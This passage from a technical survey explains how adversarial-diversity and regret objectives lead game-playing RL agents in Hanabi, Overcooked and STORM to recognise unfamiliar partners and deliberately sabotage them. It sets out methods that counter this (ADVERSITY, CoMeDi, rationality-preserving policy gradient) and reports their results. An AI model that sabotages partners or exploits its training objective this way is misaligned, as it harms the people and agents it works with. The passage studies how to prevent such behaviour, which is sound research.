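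Cui and colleagues made this count for a baseline they call self-play worst response, which is a simplified version of Charakorn and colleagues' method. They started from four existing Hanabi agents:

- Rank Bot, which prefers hints about rank and comes from other-play, the label-shuffling method of Hu and colleagues.
- Color Bot, whose designers adjusted its rewards so that it would prefer hints about colour.
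- Clone Bot, which learned by imitating records of human games.
- An agent from off-belief learning, a method that discourages arbitrary signals.

For each of the four existing agents, they trained three new ones. Each new agent played three quarters of its training games with itself, for the normal reward. In the other quarter, it played with the existing agent and the sign of every reward was reversed. The partner never changed during a game, so the new agent had both an opportunity and a reason to recognise it.

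| Existing agent | New agents' score in self-play | Their score with the existing agent | Knowingly unplayable cards per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot | 23.86 | 0.00 | 2.36 |
| Color Bot | 23.90 | 0.01 | 1.14 |
| Clone Bot | 23.90 | 0.00 | 2.17 |
| Off-belief agent | 23.82 | 0.00 | 2.04 |

Judged by their scores alone, the new agents are ideal members of a diverse population, because they are excellent players and completely incompatible with the agent they trained against. The last column shows why they are incompatible. For comparison, the off-belief agent played about 0.06 such cards per game with itself. The new agents also caused an average of 2.67 of the three lives lost per game, compared with 1.5 if both players had been equally to blame.

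The figure for Color Bot is lower because a colour hint seldom proves that a card is unplayable. The agents trained against Color Bot played cards they had received no hints about. Cui and colleagues' strict definition does not always count this as sabotage, so the table probably understates how much these agents did to end the game.

The new agents still averaged 1.57 knowingly unplayable cards per game with the three existing agents they had not trained against. Cui and colleagues conclude that the new agents sabotage every game except those with themselves. The scores mostly support this, since nearly all cross-play pairings averaged below 2 points. However, the agents trained against Color Bot and Clone Bot scored about 10 points with Rank Bot and about 9 with each other. These agents may have learned real conventions of their own, similar enough to Rank Bot's to make some progress in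 a game. The same policy can contain both sabotage and real diversity, and the objective rewards both.

New agents that had trained against the same existing agent also played badly together, although they differed only in their random seed. Their average scores ranged from 0.64 to 6.22, depending on which existing agent they had trained against.

### When the adversary maximises regret

With teammates, as with mazes, regret gives an adversary no credit for a task that nobody could do. Wang and colleagues write the cooperative regret of an ego agent with a given teammate as

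CR(π_ego, π_teammate) = J(π_teammate, BR(π_teammate)) − J(π_teammate, π_ego)

where BR(π_teammate) is a best response to the teammate. The ego agent has no influence on the first term, so minimising its regret is the same as maximising its return. For the teammate the two objectives differ. It can raise the regret by doing badly with the ego agent, but only to the extent that some other partner would have done better.

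This fixes the first game in this section, where E causes no regret. Against an ego agent that plays A with probability p, the regret is 1 − p for C and p for D. If the ego agent always plays A, the teammate does best by playing D, and the ego agent learns about the convention it was missing.

The repair depends on a good estimate of the best response. PAIRED, the maze-building method from the previous section, gets this estimate from a second learner. If that learner learns the same behavior as the first, the measured regret is zero for every action, and the adversary has no incentive to avoid E. This may be why Lauffer and colleagues found that PAIRED settled on the harmful action in a similar small game.

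Even with a perfect estimate, a teammate that maximises regret can be a bad one. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the ego agent picks a row and the teammate a column:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5 | 1 |
| **B** | 5 | 0 |

If the teammate plays X, every ego agent earns 5 and the regret is zero. If it plays Y, the best response earns 1, and an ego agent that plays A with probability p earns p, so the regret is 1 − p. The teammate therefore prefers Y unless the ego agent always plays A. It gives up at least 4 points with any partner to create a situation where the partner can make a mistake worth 1 point.

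In a longer game, the teammate does not even have to give anything up. Wang and colleagues designed a five-round game in which each player picks H, T or S every round and can see all earlier moves. Both players score 1 if they match on H or T, and 0 if one picks H and the other T. If either picks S (sabotage), both lose a point and the game ends.

| | H | T | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| **H** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
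| **T** | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **S** | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Suppose that the ego agent always plays H. Without discounting, four possible teammates would cause the following regret:

| Teammate's policy | Return with its best response | Return with the ego agent | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always H | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Always S | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Always T | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| T, but S after any mismatch | 5 | −1 | 6 |

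The teammate that always plays T is a valuable training partner because it uses a convention that the ego agent hasn't learned. The last teammate uses the same convention but adds a punishment. The best response to it is to play T every time, which never triggers the punishment, so it still earns the full 5 points in self-play. With the ego agent, it scores 0 in the first round and −1 in the second, when the game ends. Returns in this game can't be higher than 5 or lower than −1, so its regret of 6 is the maximum, and training a teammate on regret alone favors learning the punishment. An additional reward for doing well with its best response would not change that, because both T-players earn the same score with theirs.

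The punishment removes the part of the game where the ego agent could learn to adapt. After a mismatch in the first round, the punishing teammate plays S in the second, and the return is −1 whether the ego agent picks H, T or S. As with the jammed lever, the learning algorithm has no basis to prefer any of them. By contrast, with the teammate that always plays T, switching to T in the second round returns 1 and staying with H returns 0.

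The ego agent may still learn that this teammate prefers T if it sometimes tries T in the first round. But it can't learn how to recover from a wrong guess, which is the skill it needs with strangers. Suppose it trains with two teammates, one that prefers H and one that prefers T. If neither punishes mismatches, guessing once and then copying the partner averages 4.5 points, as in the five-round lever game. If both punish them, a correct guess earns 5 and a wrong one −1, so the average is at best 2.

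Wang and colleagues trained teammates on this game to maximise regret from the first move. Play can continue after 341 histories, including the empty one at the start. After more than a third of these, the last teammate produced by training picked S almost every time. That fraction counts all histories equally, even those that rarely or never occur in play, so it is not the share of games that ended in sabotage. However, Wang and colleagues note that the ego agent seldom received a positive reward with such teammates.

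### Clashing conventions, sabotage and self-interest

Agents can score poorly in cross-play without sabotaging the game. In Cui and colleagues' tests, Rank Bot and Color Bot each scored about 24 with themselves but less than 5 together, although nobody had trained either to hurt the other. Rank Bot tends to hint ranks and Color Bot tends to hint colours, so each probably misreads the other's hints. Cui and colleagues also mention that a low score may come from a brittle policy, one that fails at the slightest departure from what it encountered in self-play.

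One way to separate these cases is by how much the best possible partner could still earn from the current position. After a mismatch in the first round of the H, T and S game, a partner that switches to T can still collect 4 points with the teammate that always plays T. With the punishing teammate, no partner can do better than −1. Wang and colleagues use this difference to define when an objective encourages sabotage. It does so if a teammate can increase the objective by becoming incompetent in states that it reaches with the ego agent, so that no partner could do well from there. Knowingly playing unplayable cards in Hanabi also counts as sabotage, because a lost life hurts the team whoever the partner is. Wang and colleagues don't object to a teammate that lowers the ego agent's return in other ways. If some partner could do well with that teammate, the low return shows that the ego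 agent has a convention to learn.

Lauffer and colleagues look instead at whether the incompatibility was necessary. The teams (A, C) and (B, E) score 0 when mixed because each plays the actions that suit it best, and neither could change its actions without scoring less in self-play. Replacing C with D lowers scores in both self-play and cross-play, so the loss in cross-play can't be a side effect of a better convention. Lauffer and colleagues count a policy as rational if it is a best response to at least one possible partner. The punishing teammate meets this standard because it is a best response to a partner that always plays T, so the two approaches classify it differently.

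If an ego agent stops improving, that doesn't prove sabotage either. Wang and colleagues describe a task in which two agents simultaneously fetch one of two objects each, and succeed only if they fetch different ones. If one teammate always takes the first object and another always takes the second, no ego agent can do well with both. Choosing at random fails half the time with each teammate. More training would not help, even though both teammates are fully cooperative.

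Behaviour alone sometimes cannot show whether an agent is sabotaging its partner. Wang and colleagues imagine a robot chef in a narrow kitchen that cooks well but stops for the rest of the game if its partner comes too close. The robot may have learned this from an objective that puts safety first, or from a regret objective, because the current ego agent tends to come too close and a blocked kitchen increases the ego agent's regret. The two robots would act identically, so Wang and colleagues treat sabotage as a property of the training objective, not of the policy.

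In games where the players' interests partly differ, an agent may also hurt its partner because it gains by doing so. Lauffer and colleagues include the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Each cell lists the victim's payoff first.

| | Adversary swerves | Adversary goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Victim swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Victim goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

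An adversary that minimises the victim's payoff goes straight every time, and the victim learns to swerve. The adversary then gets 1, the highest payoff in the table, so an ordinary selfish driver would have done the same, and the victim has learned something useful about selfish drivers. If the victim had kept going straight, the adversary would have lost 10 points by going straight and only 1 by swerving. Going straight would then have been self-sabotage, so whether a move is self-sabotage also depends on what the partner does.

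Strange behaviour is a poor guide to whether an agent is sabotaging itself. In Gleave and colleagues' experiments, a simulated robot that lay on the ground to stop a runner looked as if it had given up, but it was winning. Lauffer and colleagues found real sabotage in a game with partly opposed interests, once they gave the adversary an action that took a point from both players.

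## First view: stop agents from recognising an unfamiliar partner

The sabotaging Hanabi agents scored almost 24 points when paired with themselves (self-play) and almost nothing when paired with the agents they had trained against (cross-play). They could do this only because they could tell who their partner was. An agent that can't tell self-play from cross-play has to play the same way in both, so sabotaging an unfamiliar partner would also lower its self-play score.

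A short calculation shows how much this should help. Suppose that an agent has seen some history of play and could now sabotage the game. Let P be the probability, given that history, that its partner is a stranger, in which case the training objective reverses the sign of the reward. If sabotage would cost the agent's own team x points and a mixed team y points, it raises the objective only when

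P · y > (1 − P) · x

After a failed handshake, P is close to 1, so sabotage is worthwhile even if x is large. If the history gives no information about the partner, P stays at the share of training games played with strangers. That share was a quarter in the Hanabi baseline, so sabotage would be worthwhile only if y were more than three times x. In the repeated lever game, a matching pair loses 2 points per round when the machine is jammed, and a mismatched pair loses only 1. In Hanabi, three deliberate misplays lose about 24 points in self-play, and a mixed team can lose hardly more than that. Neither form of sabotage would be worthwhile for an agent that couldn't tell whether its partner was a stranger.

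A real convention easily passes the same test, because x is zero for a team that pulls right instead of left. Hiding the partner's identity should therefore discourage very harmful sabotage without discouraging new conventions, and the designer doesn't have to define which actions count as sabotage. Two groups of researchers built algorithms on this idea in 2023.

### ADVERSITY: a new partner at every turn

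Cui and colleagues call their method ADVERSITY, short for adversarial diversity. It builds on off-belief learning, which prevents agents from giving arbitrary meanings to their actions.

In Hanabi, a player's belief is the probability it assigns to each hand it might be holding. The belief depends on the hints so far and on how the player thinks its partner chooses hints. Suppose an agent happens to hint a colour more often when its partner holds a playable card. In self-play, the partner learns to play a card after such a hint. The team scores, which strengthens the habit, and the hint comes to mean "play" only within this team.

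Off-belief learning breaks the loop by changing how the agent interprets past moves. At each turn, the algorithm replaces the hidden cards with imagined ones, drawn as if a player acting at random had made all the earlier moves. It then simulates the agent's move and the partner's reply with these cards, and learns from the resulting rewards. If the hint was "red", the imagined card is still red, but it is only as likely to be playable as any red card, so treating the hint as a private signal to play no longer earns points. *The Convention Gap* (2026) explains that past actions then carry almost no information beyond their literal content. Training can continue in levels, each assuming that the policy from the level below made the past moves, so later levels can build richer conventions on literal meanings.

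ADVERSITY starts with one existing agent, the repulser, and trains a new agent to play differently. Each turn of training has five steps:

1. The new agent chooses a move based on everything it has observed.
2. The algorithm draws a partner, which is the repulser with probability λ and otherwise a copy of the new agent.
3. It draws imagined hidden cards that fit the history. If the partner is the repulser, it assumes that the repulser made all the earlier moves. Otherwise, it assumes that the policy from the level below made them.
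4. It plays the agent's move and the partner's reply in the imagined game. If the partner is the repulser, it reverses the sign of both rewards. Cui and colleagues call this case a repulsive fictitious transition.
5. The real game continues with the agent's move, and the next turn brings a new draw.

The learning target for the chosen move is

w · (r′ₜ + γ r′ₜ₊₁) + γ² V(next imagined history)

where r′ₜ and r′ₜ₊₁ are the two imagined rewards, w is −1 with the repulser and 1 otherwise, and V estimates the future value under the same random switching. Because the draw comes after the agent has chosen its move, nothing in the history can reveal the partner. Swapping partners in the real game would have disturbed the course of play, which is why the swap happens only in the imagined one.

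Cui and colleagues used the same four existing agents as in their sabotage experiment and again trained three new agents for each.

| Existing agent | New agents in self-play | With the existing agent | With new agents from other seeds | Knowingly unplayable cards per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot | 24.22 | 1.94 | 24.09 | 0.06 |
| Color Bot | 24.03 | 2.98 | 10.93 | 0.10 |
| Clone Bot | 23.94 | 7.48 | 21.38 | 0.05 |
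| Off-belief agent | 24.11 | 9.07 | 8.33 | 0.09 |

The baseline agents had knowingly played between 1 and 2.5 unplayable cards per game with these partners. The new agents played at most 0.10, about as many as an off-belief agent plays by mistake or as a gamble. The new agents were responsible for 1.42 of the three lives lost per game, roughly half.

The agents trained against Rank Bot are the best evidence of real diversity. They learned to use colour hints to point out playable cards, and scored about 20 points with Color Bot although they had never trained with it. The agents from all three seeds also learned nearly the same convention. The results for the off-belief agent are less convincing. The three agents that should have differed from it scored 1.67, 5.53 and 20.00 with it, so one of them barely differed.

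Hiding the partner may not fully explain the low sabotage counts. Cui and colleagues trained seven levels, starting with λ = 0.25 and lowering it by 0.08 per level until it reached zero. The last three levels therefore had no adversarial objective, and every score in the table comes from the seventh. The agents stayed different because each level inherited its beliefs from the one below, but any tendency to sabotage in the early levels could have disappeared during the later ones, when nothing rewarded it.

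The method works only in turn-based games where everyone sees each move. It also needs a simulator that can start from an imagined position. Cui and colleagues say its main limitation is the amount of computation it needs, since every new agent requires a series of policies and belief models. They trained single agents against single repulsers rather than a large population.

Overcooked fails the first condition because both cooks move at once. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh raise a more basic difficulty in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*. The cooks see the whole kitchen, so there is no hidden information to resample. If a stranger leaves a plate where no familiar teammate would put it, reinterpreting past moves cannot make the scene look like self-play.

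### CoMeDi: choosing what to differ from

Sarkar and colleagues developed a method for such games called CoMeDi, short for "Cross-play optimized, Mixed-play enforced Diversity". It trains conventions one after another. The first comes from ordinary self-play. To train each later one, the algorithm repeatedly measures how well the new convention plays with every earlier one and picks the earlier convention that scores highest, π*. The new convention π then trains to

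maximise J(π, π) − α J(π, π*) + β J_mixed(π, π*)

The first two terms follow adversarial diversity, and J_mixed is the return from mixed-play, which should prevent sabotage.

Sarkar and colleagues justify the choice of π* by asking how much a new convention improves the set. They score a set by taking each possible test partner, finding the member that plays best with it, and averaging those returns. If a test partner uses the new convention with probability p, adding that convention raises the score by at least

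p · [J(π, π) − J(π, π*)]

A new convention is therefore worth little if even one earlier convention already works well with it.

In the ten-lever game, penalising a new team's average cross-play score with all earlier teams could fail to produce a new convention. Suppose that nine teams already use the nine levers that give a reward of 1, and only the lever that gives 0.9 is free. A tenth team that copies one of the nine has an average cross-play score of about 0.11. With a penalty weight of 0.25, copying scores about 0.97 after the penalty, more than the 0.9 for the free lever. If the penalty instead applies to the cross-play score with the most compatible team, copying scores only 0.75, and the new team chooses the free lever.

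Handshakes are a problem because hardly any real partner will use them, so p is close to zero for a convention that relies on them.

### How mixed-play works

A mixed-play game has two phases, separated by a randomly chosen time step. Before that step, the algorithm randomly picks either π or π* to choose each player's action at every step, and does not train on the results. From that step on, both players follow π, and the algorithm trains on the rewards as in ordinary self-play.

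The new convention therefore has to do well from positions that normally arise only with a stranger. If a cook blocks the kitchen after a failed handshake, its partner might by then be its own teammate, and the team would lose its reward. Mixed-play thus reduces an agent's reward when it guesses wrong about its partner, whereas ADVERSITY makes a stranger and a teammate equally likely after every history.

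In the five-round lever game with the jamming lever, suppose the earlier convention always pulls left. The new one pulls right, but jams the machine for the rest of the game once anyone has pulled left. In cross-play, jamming lowers the score in each of the last four rounds from 0 to −1, which adds 4α to the objective. Now suppose a mixed-play game switches to self-play after the first round. There is a three-quarters chance that at least one player has pulled left by then, in which case the team jams for four rounds and scores −4 instead of 4. The average loss is 6 points, which subtracts 6β from the objective. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, the weights Sarkar and colleagues used in Overcooked, jamming adds 2 to the objective and subtracts 6.

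The penalty depends on agents being unable to identify each other again after the switch. Suppose each player has a lamp it can turn on in any round without losing points, and the team jams only if a partner's lamp was off in the round before. After the switch, both players turn on their lamps, so they lose one round instead of four. The average loss drops to 1.5 points, while the gain from sabotaging a partner that never uses its lamp is still 2. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that designers remove such signals or deduct points for using them.

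*Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) keeps the switch but replaces mixed-play with simulated self-play that starts from positions reached in cross-play, which requires fewer real games. Wang and colleagues use a similar switch to collect training data for their regret-based method.

### CoMeDi's experiments

Sarkar and colleagues first used a game called Blind Bandits, in which two players repeatedly choose left or right without seeing each other's choices. One convention depends on only two of the moves, so a random pair reaches it a quarter of the time. The other requires every move to be right, which a random pair achieves once in 64 games when each player has three moves. In ten runs, penalising cross-play consistently led the second team to the rare convention. With a baseline that rewarded differences in the players' actions, both teams almost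 always learned the common one. Handshakes are impossible in this game, so the researchers set β to zero and the result doesn't test mixed-play. They also argue that off-belief learning would never find the rare convention, because it starts by assuming a random partner.

Balance Beam was the direct test of mixed-play. Two players stand on a line with five positions and must each move one or two places, twice. They score a point whenever they land on the same position, lose a little for any distance between them, and take a large penalty if one steps off the line. A perfect score is 2. The first convention broke ties by moving right, so a useful second one should suit a partner that moves left. The researchers wrote such a partner by hand and trained the second convention with four values of β:

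| β | Self-play | Cross-play with the first convention | Cross-play games in which a player stepped off | Score with the left-moving partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 1.128 |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 1.272 |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 1.384 |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 1.232 |

Without mixed-play, the new team had the lowest cross-play score, but it sometimes lost on purpose and played worse even with itself. At β = 0.5, it played perfectly with itself and best with the left-moving partner. At β = 1, it copied the first convention exactly in 24% of cross-play games, so too much mixed-play can remove the diversity the method should produce.

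The largest experiment paired the agents with people in Overcooked kitchens. The researchers trained eight conventions with each of three methods: CoMeDi, the same method without mixed-play, and the baseline that rewards different actions. For each set, they trained one agent to play well with itself while imitating all eight conventions. A plain self-play agent was the fourth partner. Twenty-five people recruited online played two 40-second rounds with each agent, in random order, in two kitchens.

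| Partner | Cramped Room | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 4.72 | 3.68 |
| CoMeDi without mixed-play | 4.28 | 2.48 |
| Different actions | 3.36 | 2.24 |
| Self-play | 3.68 | 2.08 |

CoMeDi's lead over the other agents was statistically significant in both kitchens, and participants also rated it best. The most informative comparison is with the agent trained without mixed-play, because the two methods differ only in β. The gap between these two agents is larger in Coordination Ring, where players easily get in each other's way. But in that kitchen, the CoMeDi agent also did better when paired with a copy of itself, serving an average of 5.36 dishes compared with 3.06 for the agent without mixed-play. Some of its advantage with people may therefore come from general skill rather than from the absence of sabotage.

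Sarkar and colleagues also report that CoMeDi surpassed human-level performance. For Coordination Ring, they base this on a comparison with the average score of people paired with an expert human player, which was 3.25 (p = 0.045). This comparison is much weaker than the one between the agents, because only eight people played with the expert, they did so in person after practising with the AI agents, and none of them belonged to the group of 25.

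The study offers limited evidence that people needed all eight conventions. In Coordination Ring, 20 of the 25 participants mostly followed the first convention, which came from plain self-play. Three mostly followed another convention and two mostly followed a third, though nobody kept to a single one throughout. The agent also had no memory, so it could break a routine it had established with a person earlier in the game, which one participant complained about.

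### Sabotage that doesn't need recognition

Lauffer and colleagues object that confusing an agent about its partner cannot prevent one kind of sabotage, because the agent can gain from it without knowing who the partner is. In the game with a dominated action, playing D instead of C lowers the score of the agent's own team by 0.1 and that of a mixed team by 1. Each player makes one move and sees nothing beforehand, so the agent already cannot tell self-play from cross-play. If a quarter of its partners are strangers, the agent still gains by playing D, because the expected harm to mixed teams (0.25 × 1) is greater than the expected loss to its own team (0.75 × 0.1).

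Mixed-play can't add anything beyond self-play here because the game has only one move. If the switch comes before that move, the game is ordinary self-play, and if it comes afterwards, there is nothing left to play. At best, β gives self-play more weight. Suppose that the earlier team plays B with E, and the new one chooses between A with C and A with D. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, C is worth 2. D is worth 2.05, with 1.8 from self-play and 0.25 from its average cross-play score of −0.5. Raising β above 1.5 or lowering α enough would make C the better choice. Either change would also make it harder for legitimate conventions with slightly lower scores to enter the population.

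ADVERSITY doesn't apply to the game as it stands because both players move at once. In a turn-based version, the player with C, D and E moves first and the repulser always answers with B. With λ = 0.25, C is worth 0.75 and D is worth 0.925, so the first level learns to sabotage. The later levels, where λ is zero, would stop playing D because it earns only 0.9 in self-play. But nothing would make them differ from the repulser either, since without hidden information in the game, the earlier levels' beliefs couldn't preserve a difference.

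The objection doesn't apply to sabotage that would greatly lower an agent's score in self-play, such as jamming the machine for several rounds or misplaying three cards in Hanabi. An agent has an incentive to do this only if it can recognise its partner, so hiding the partner's identity still removes the incentive.

Lauffer and colleagues also found CoMeDi agents sabotaging their partners in Overcooked and STORM, and suggest that these games may contain the same structure as the one with the dominated action. The agents' ability to recognise an unfamiliar partner explains the Overcooked result at least as well. They blocked the plate dispenser in cross-play but still delivered plenty of soup with their own teammates, so they must have been able to tell the two situations apart. Mixed-play had either failed to hide the difference or penalised sabotage too little.

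## Second view: require every adversary to be rational

CoMeDi's cooks could tell familiar partners from strangers and sabotaged the strangers. Lauffer and colleagues still let agents recognise each other, but an adversary can learn to lower a partner's return only by following a policy that would be ideal with some other partner.

Walking anticlockwise around a kitchen meets this condition because it is the best way to work with a partner who does the same. Standing in front of the plate dispenser for the whole game fails it, because that is never the best way to work with a partner who is trying to serve soup.

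Lauffer and colleagues build the condition into the training problem and call the result rationality-preserving policy optimisation. If Oᵢ is the adversarial objective of agent i, such as a low return for its partner or a low cross-play score, the agent has to

maximise over πᵢ: Oᵢ(π₁, …, π_m)
subject to: πᵢ is a best response to at least one partner policy π′

The partner π′ does not have to take part in the training. It only has to be a policy that somebody could play.

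### What the constraint excludes

In the game with the jammed machine, the adversary's column C yields 1 only with the victim's row A, D yields 1 only with row B, and E takes a point from both players. If π′ plays A with probability p′, then C yields p′, D yields 1 − p′ and E yields −1. C is a best response when p′ is at least one half, and D is when p′ is at most one half. E always yields less than either, so it is not a best response to any partner. The adversary therefore has to use C, D or a mixture of the two.

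If the victim always plays A, the adversary now does the most damage by playing D, and the victim scores 0. The victim can raise its score by playing B more often. Once it plays B more than half the time, C becomes the more damaging column, and the victim does better by playing A more often. In the only equilibrium, the victim plays each row half the time and scores 0.5 on average with any rational partner.

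This improves the victim's worst case but not necessarily its average. If half of all strangers play C and half play D, a victim that always plays A also averages 0.5. A victim can learn more from the same pressure in a game with several rounds, where it can find out which convention its partner uses if it knows both.

The constraint also prevents the kind of sabotage that Lauffer and colleagues say CoMeDi and ADVERSITY cannot. In their example, column D is dominated, so it can't be a best response to any partner. Adversarial diversity with the constraint then finds the two honest teams, (A, C) and (B, E), at any positive weight λ on cross-play.

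The designer therefore no longer has to keep λ low and exclude real conventions that score slightly less in self-play. If a team scores 1 on the left and 0.7 on the right, choosing right is still the best response to a partner who chooses right, so the constraint permits it. The designer can set λ high enough to bring that convention into the population.

However, the constraint also narrows the range of partners that the victim prepares for. In the game where E scores 1 with either row and the other columns score at most 0.9, only E is rational. Lauffer and colleagues' constrained adversary played E, and so did both teams in a constrained population. This is the right outcome if every stranger will notice E. But if a person overlooks E and plays C, the pair scores 0.9 when the victim answers with A and nothing when it answers with B, and training has given the victim no reason to prefer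 A.

A rational adversary can still hurt itself in a particular pairing. In the game of chicken, going straight is the best response to a driver who swerves, so the rationality constraint permits an adversary to go straight even against a victim who does the same, and both crash. In Lauffer and colleagues' runs, the constraint did not change how either driver behaved.

Taken literally, the rationality condition is much weaker in larger games. If one cook blocks the serving counter all game, the score stays at zero whatever the other cook does. Every policy is then a best response to that cook, including one that blocks the plate dispenser. None of the small tables has a row where every response earns the same score. In a kitchen, preventing sabotage therefore depends on how the agents learn as well as on the definition.

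### Why nothing changes in zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, the adversary's payoff is the negative of the victim's. A policy that minimises the victim's return is therefore a best response to the victim. It satisfies the constraint with the victim as π′, so the constraint excludes no policy that the adversary would have chosen.

Lauffer and colleagues checked this in rock-paper-scissors. The adversary and the victim kept switching between the three moves during training and behaved much the same with or without the constraint.

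### Teaching an adversary through a training partner

An algorithm can't easily test whether a policy is rational, because it would have to search all possible partners for one that makes the policy optimal. Rational policy gradient (RPG) avoids this search by supplying a partner and letting the adversary learn a best response to it.

Each agent that has an adversarial objective becomes a base agent and receives its own training partner, the manipulator. They pursue different goals:

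- Base agent i maximises U(πᵢ, πᴹᵢ), its own return when it plays with its manipulator.
- The manipulator maximises Oᵢ(π₁, …, π_m), the adversarial objective that the base agent would otherwise have had.

So the base agent gets no reward for lowering anyone's return. The manipulator does, but it doesn't play in the games that Oᵢ measures, and can influence them only through what the base agent learns from playing with it. An agent without an adversarial objective, such as the victim in adversarial training, trains as usual, without a manipulator. After training, the designer keeps the base agents and discards the manipulators.

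Researchers call this kind of influence opponent shaping. They developed it for games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which self-interested learners often betray each other. A learner that anticipates how its behaviour will change the other learner's next update may be able to steer both towards cooperation. Lauffer and colleagues believe they are the first to use the technique for adversarial training.

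The manipulator's policy does not appear in Oᵢ, so an ordinary gradient would give it no information about how to change. RPG therefore evaluates Oᵢ after the base agents have taken a learning step. If θᵢ stands for the weights of base agent i, θᴹᵢ for those of its manipulator, and α and β for step sizes, the updates are

θ′ᵢ = θᵢ + α ∇_θᵢ U(θᵢ, θᴹᵢ)

θᴹᵢ ← θᴹᵢ + β ∇_θᴹᵢ Oᵢ(θ′₁, …, θ′_m)

The updated weights θ′ᵢ depend on how the manipulator played, so the gradient in the lower line can capture how the manipulator affects the adversarial objective through the base agent's learning step.

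The jammed-machine game shows how this works. Suppose that the victim always plays A. The adversary plays D with probability d and otherwise C, leaving E aside for the moment. Its manipulator takes the victim's seat and plays B with probability b. Together they earn

U = db + (1 − d)(1 − b)

This return changes with d at a rate of 2b − 1. If the agents adjust their probabilities directly, one learning step gives

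d′ = d + α(2b − 1)

The victim will earn 1 − d′ with the updated adversary. Raising b lowers that return at a rate of 2α, so the manipulator learns to play B more often.

With d = 0.2, b = 0.3 and α = 0.1, the adversary's next step lowers d to 0.16. If the manipulator had played B with probability 0.4, d would have fallen only to 0.18. The manipulator keeps raising b, and once b passes one half, the adversary starts to play D more often. In the end, the manipulator always plays B and the adversary always plays D, so the adversary scores 1 with its manipulator and 0 with the victim.

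The manipulator can't teach the adversary to play E in this way. E earns −1 whatever b is, while C and D never earn less than 0, so every learning step moves the adversary away from E.

### One round of training

In full, an update of RPG goes through five steps:

1. Copy the weights of every base agent.
2. Let each copy play with its manipulator and take a learning step towards a higher return. Repeat this N times, where N is the look-ahead.
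3. Let the updated copies play with each other, or with the victim, in the pairings that the adversarial objective measures.
4. Change each manipulator in the direction that would have led the copies to learn something better for that objective.
5. Return to the original base agents and let each take one ordinary learning step with its manipulator.

The usual loss functions in reinforcement learning discard information about how one agent's actions affect another's learning. Lauffer and colleagues use an estimator called Loaded DiCE, which preserves this information when the algorithm can learn only from sampled games.

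Looking further ahead makes training more stable. In the jammed-machine game, the equal mixture of A and B is an unstable equilibrium, and ordinary learners tend to circle it. When N was large enough, the manipulator could anticipate the victim's response to a change in the adversary's play, and the victim settled on the equal mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, the agents converged on playing each move a third of the time when N was greater than eight. The guarantee of 0.5 therefore depends on training reaching the equilibrium.

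According to *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), methods that differentiate through an opponent's learning need to know the opponent's parameters, payoffs and learning rule, among other things. This is a serious obstacle when the opponent belongs to someone else. It matters less for RPG because the designer trains both the base agents and their manipulators, and the finished agents do no shaping when they meet an unfamiliar agent.

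Another problem is that base agents train with their manipulators but play the real games with other agents. A neural network can behave badly in situations that were absent from its training. A manipulator could exploit this by keeping its base agent's training so unlike the real games that the base agent plays them very badly. The adversarial objective would then improve even though the base agent had learned no alternative convention.

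Lauffer and colleagues counter this with partner-play regularisation. They add games with the base agent's actual partners to its training data, with a small weight, ε. The base agent tries to score well in these games too, so it has no reason to sabotage them. They used an ε of 0.15 in STORM and 0.1 in Overcooked and Hanabi. Weights from 0.05 to 0.1 worked better for finding different conventions, and weights from 0.1 to 0.2 for making agents robust. If ε is too large, the manipulator loses all influence over what the base agent learns.

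### Five algorithms

A manipulator can pursue any adversarial objective, so Lauffer and colleagues were able to adapt several existing methods:

- **AP-RPG** searches for weaknesses in a finished agent. The victim stays fixed, and the manipulator leads an adversary towards a rational policy with which the victim scores badly.
- **AT-RPG** is adversarial training with the constraint. It works like AP-RPG, but the victim learns at the same time.
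- **PAIRED-RPG** trains an agent with partners that maximise its regret, estimated as the return of a second learner minus that of the agent.
- **PAIRED-A-RPG** uses the same regret objective to attack a finished agent, which stays fixed while the adversary, its manipulator and the second learner train.
- **AD-RPG** is adversarial diversity with one manipulator for each member of the population.

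Designers usually train an adversarially diverse population one member at a time. AD-RPG trains all members together, so each one encounters the others' current weaknesses and can learn to cope with them through partner-play. Lauffer and colleagues use AD-RPG to find conventions and to train robust agents.

### An attack by walking the other way

The clearest example of a rational attack comes from Cramped Room, the smallest Overcooked kitchen. Lauffer and colleagues trained an agent by self-play until it scored 240 when paired with itself, then looked for adversaries that would lower its score.

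An ordinary adversary stood in front of the plate dispenser, and the pair served nothing. Almost any other cook would also have served nothing with that partner, so the result revealed little about the victim.

The adversary from AP-RPG circled the kitchen anticlockwise. The victim had learned to circle clockwise and expected its partner to do the same. When they met, each waited for the other to step aside, and the score fell to 4.6, but Lauffer and colleagues give it as zero on their project page.

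Going anticlockwise works well with a partner who does it too, so this attack exposes something the victim could learn. The clash is also avoidable, since AD-RPG agents from different teams worked together in the same kitchen without any loss. A low score with a rational adversary can therefore mean that the victim never learned to give way, even in a kitchen where good cooks don't need incompatible conventions.

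### Seven victims and three attacks

Lauffer and colleagues made a broader comparison in the variant of STORM where agents can't see each other's position. They chose this variant to rule out policies that react to where the partner goes. They trained victims by seven methods, fixed the victims' policies, and then trained new adversaries against each victim. The ordinary attack, AP, minimises the victim's return without any constraint.

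| Victim's training method | Reward in training | Ordinary attack (AP) | Rational attack on return (AP-RPG) | Rational attack on regret (PAIRED-A-RPG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Adversarial training (AT) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PAIRED | 0.13 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Adversarial diversity (AD) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PAIRED-RPG | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| AT-RPG | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
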